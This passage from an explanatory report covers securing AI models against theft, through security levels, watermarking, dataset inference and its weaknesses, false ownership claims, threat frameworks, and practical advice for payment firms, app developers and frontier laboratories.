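The 2024 study left out training data and source code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better. These include most of what goes into a training recipe. An owner can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation.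 The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The limits on sharing are informal at the second level and strict at the fifth, where the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

The experts' more useful judgement for most owners is that even amateurs could exploit leaked credentials, wrong settings, former employees and tricks played on staff, because these routes depend on the owner's mistakes and not on the attacker's skill. This is the opinion of about 20 specialists, but it fits the incidents at DeepSeek, Microsoft and the companies that Wiz surveyed.

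The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI has made skilled attacks much cheaper since the specialists met in May 2025. RAND assigned measures to levels according to what each group of attackers could do at the time. If amateurs can soon use AI to attack as skilfully as a criminal syndicate, a company that chose SL2 to protect itself only from opportunists may also need some of the measures in SL3.

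### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who finds a suspicious model on the market needs evidence that it is a copy. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes watermarks for this purpose. The owner can write a pattern into the model's weights or train the model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs. Copying the model file also copies the watermark, but a thief who extracts the model through queries may never send the secret inputs, so the surrogate may not learn the odd answers.

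Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, tests for a trace of the owner's training data that any copy of the model might carry, however it was stolen. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so those examples lie further from the boundary between two answers. The owner takes some private training examples and some similar ones that were not used to train the model, and measures how far each input has to change before the suspect model changes its answer. An owner who can only query the suspect model does this by changing the input in random directions until the answer changes. If the private examples lie further from the boundary on average, the suspect model has probably learned from them, either directly or through the owner's model.

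A single example proves nothing, but the evidence adds up. Suppose the private examples score higher by half a standard deviation on average. With $n$ examples in each group, the test statistic is about

$$z = 0.5\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 50 in each group, $z$ is 2.5, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. Maini and colleagues reported over 99% confidence on several image datasets after revealing only 50 private examples. The method doesn't affect honest users, because the owner doesn't change the model.

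Szyller and others later showed two serious problems with dataset inference in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*. The test can accuse an independent model whose maker used different data of the same kind. This would matter for a fraud scorer, because two payment companies in one country have much the same kind of data. A thief can also hide the trace by training the copy to resist adversarial examples, though this makes the copy somewhat less accurate.

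An owner can also falsely accuse someone of stealing a model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) showed that a dishonest accuser can search for inputs on which other people's models behave oddly, then present them as a secret watermark chosen long ago. This worked against common ownership tests and against an Amazon image-recognition service. A court or arbitrator would therefore need proof that the accuser chose the test inputs honestly and fixed them before the suspect model appeared. A dated record lodged with a third party could prove the timing.

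Even an honest owner who tests enough models will accuse someone wrongly. At a 1% false-positive rate, testing 1,000 unrelated models produces about ten false matches. Together with the Radioactivity result, this suggests treating a match on any of these tests only as a reason to investigate. Access logs, account records and records of employees' uploads are better evidence of how a model was taken, but an owner has them only if it began recording before the theft.

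### What the security frameworks cover

Security teams often work from published lists of threats, which classify model theft in different ways. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Azure and Proofpoint cases, has one technique for taking a model through its query interface and another for taking it "via cyber means", which covers ordinary file theft. The OWASP AI Exchange, a guide from a software-security non-profit, sorts threats by where they arise. It separates theft through use from direct theft of the model, which it divides into theft during development and theft from the running system. Leaks of training data and code have their own entries.

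The 2025 taxonomy by NIST, the US standards agency, treats model extraction as a privacy attack in which someone learns about a model by querying it. It has no class for copying the model file, which NIST covers in its general cybersecurity guidance. That division is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but a team that used it as a complete checklist could spend months on extraction and never check who can open the storage folder. Of the three, OWASP's guide fits this problem best because it also covers development systems separately, and those hold the training data and most of the stray copies.

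### Where to start

A small service, such as a regional payment company with its own fraud scorer, should start by securing what outsiders can already reach. It takes a few days to check which storage folders are public, which keys are in the code and which former employees still have logins. Even amateurs can use these openings, and closing them protects customers' data as well as the model. The company should restrict access to its labelled payment records most tightly, since a rival can't buy those labels.

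To make the model harder to steal through queries, the company should stop customers from setting the model's features directly, if it can, and return scores no more precise than merchants use. A simple rate limit is also worth having, but watermarks and altered answers aren't, because they have worked poorly in tests and the company probably has no one who could maintain them.

An app developer who puts a model on customers' phones should assume that anyone who wants the file can get it. Encryption will delay a casual thief, but it may not be worth the effort for a small model that resembles dozens of free ones. If the model is valuable, the developer can keep it on a server, though the feature then won't work offline. A compromise is to put a general model on the phone and keep the specialised part, or the data it needs, on the server. A watermark in the weights makes more sense here than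 for a query service, since a thief who copies the file copies the watermark too.

A frontier laboratory has to defend against both routes, because its attackers include rivals that send millions of queries and governments that want the weights. It can make distillation slower and more expensive by hiding the full reasoning, linking related accounts and sharing information with other providers, but it can't prevent distillation while it sells useful answers to the public. Theft of the weights is the greater loss, because the thief gets the exact model and the laboratory can't undo the theft. The weights are also what a laboratory can protect best, because they are a few large files that hardly anyone needs to copy. SL3 is a sensible minimum because it covers insiders and organised criminals. Confidential computing and isolated storage take years to build, so a laboratory that expects to need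 SL4 should start on them before its models require that level of protection.
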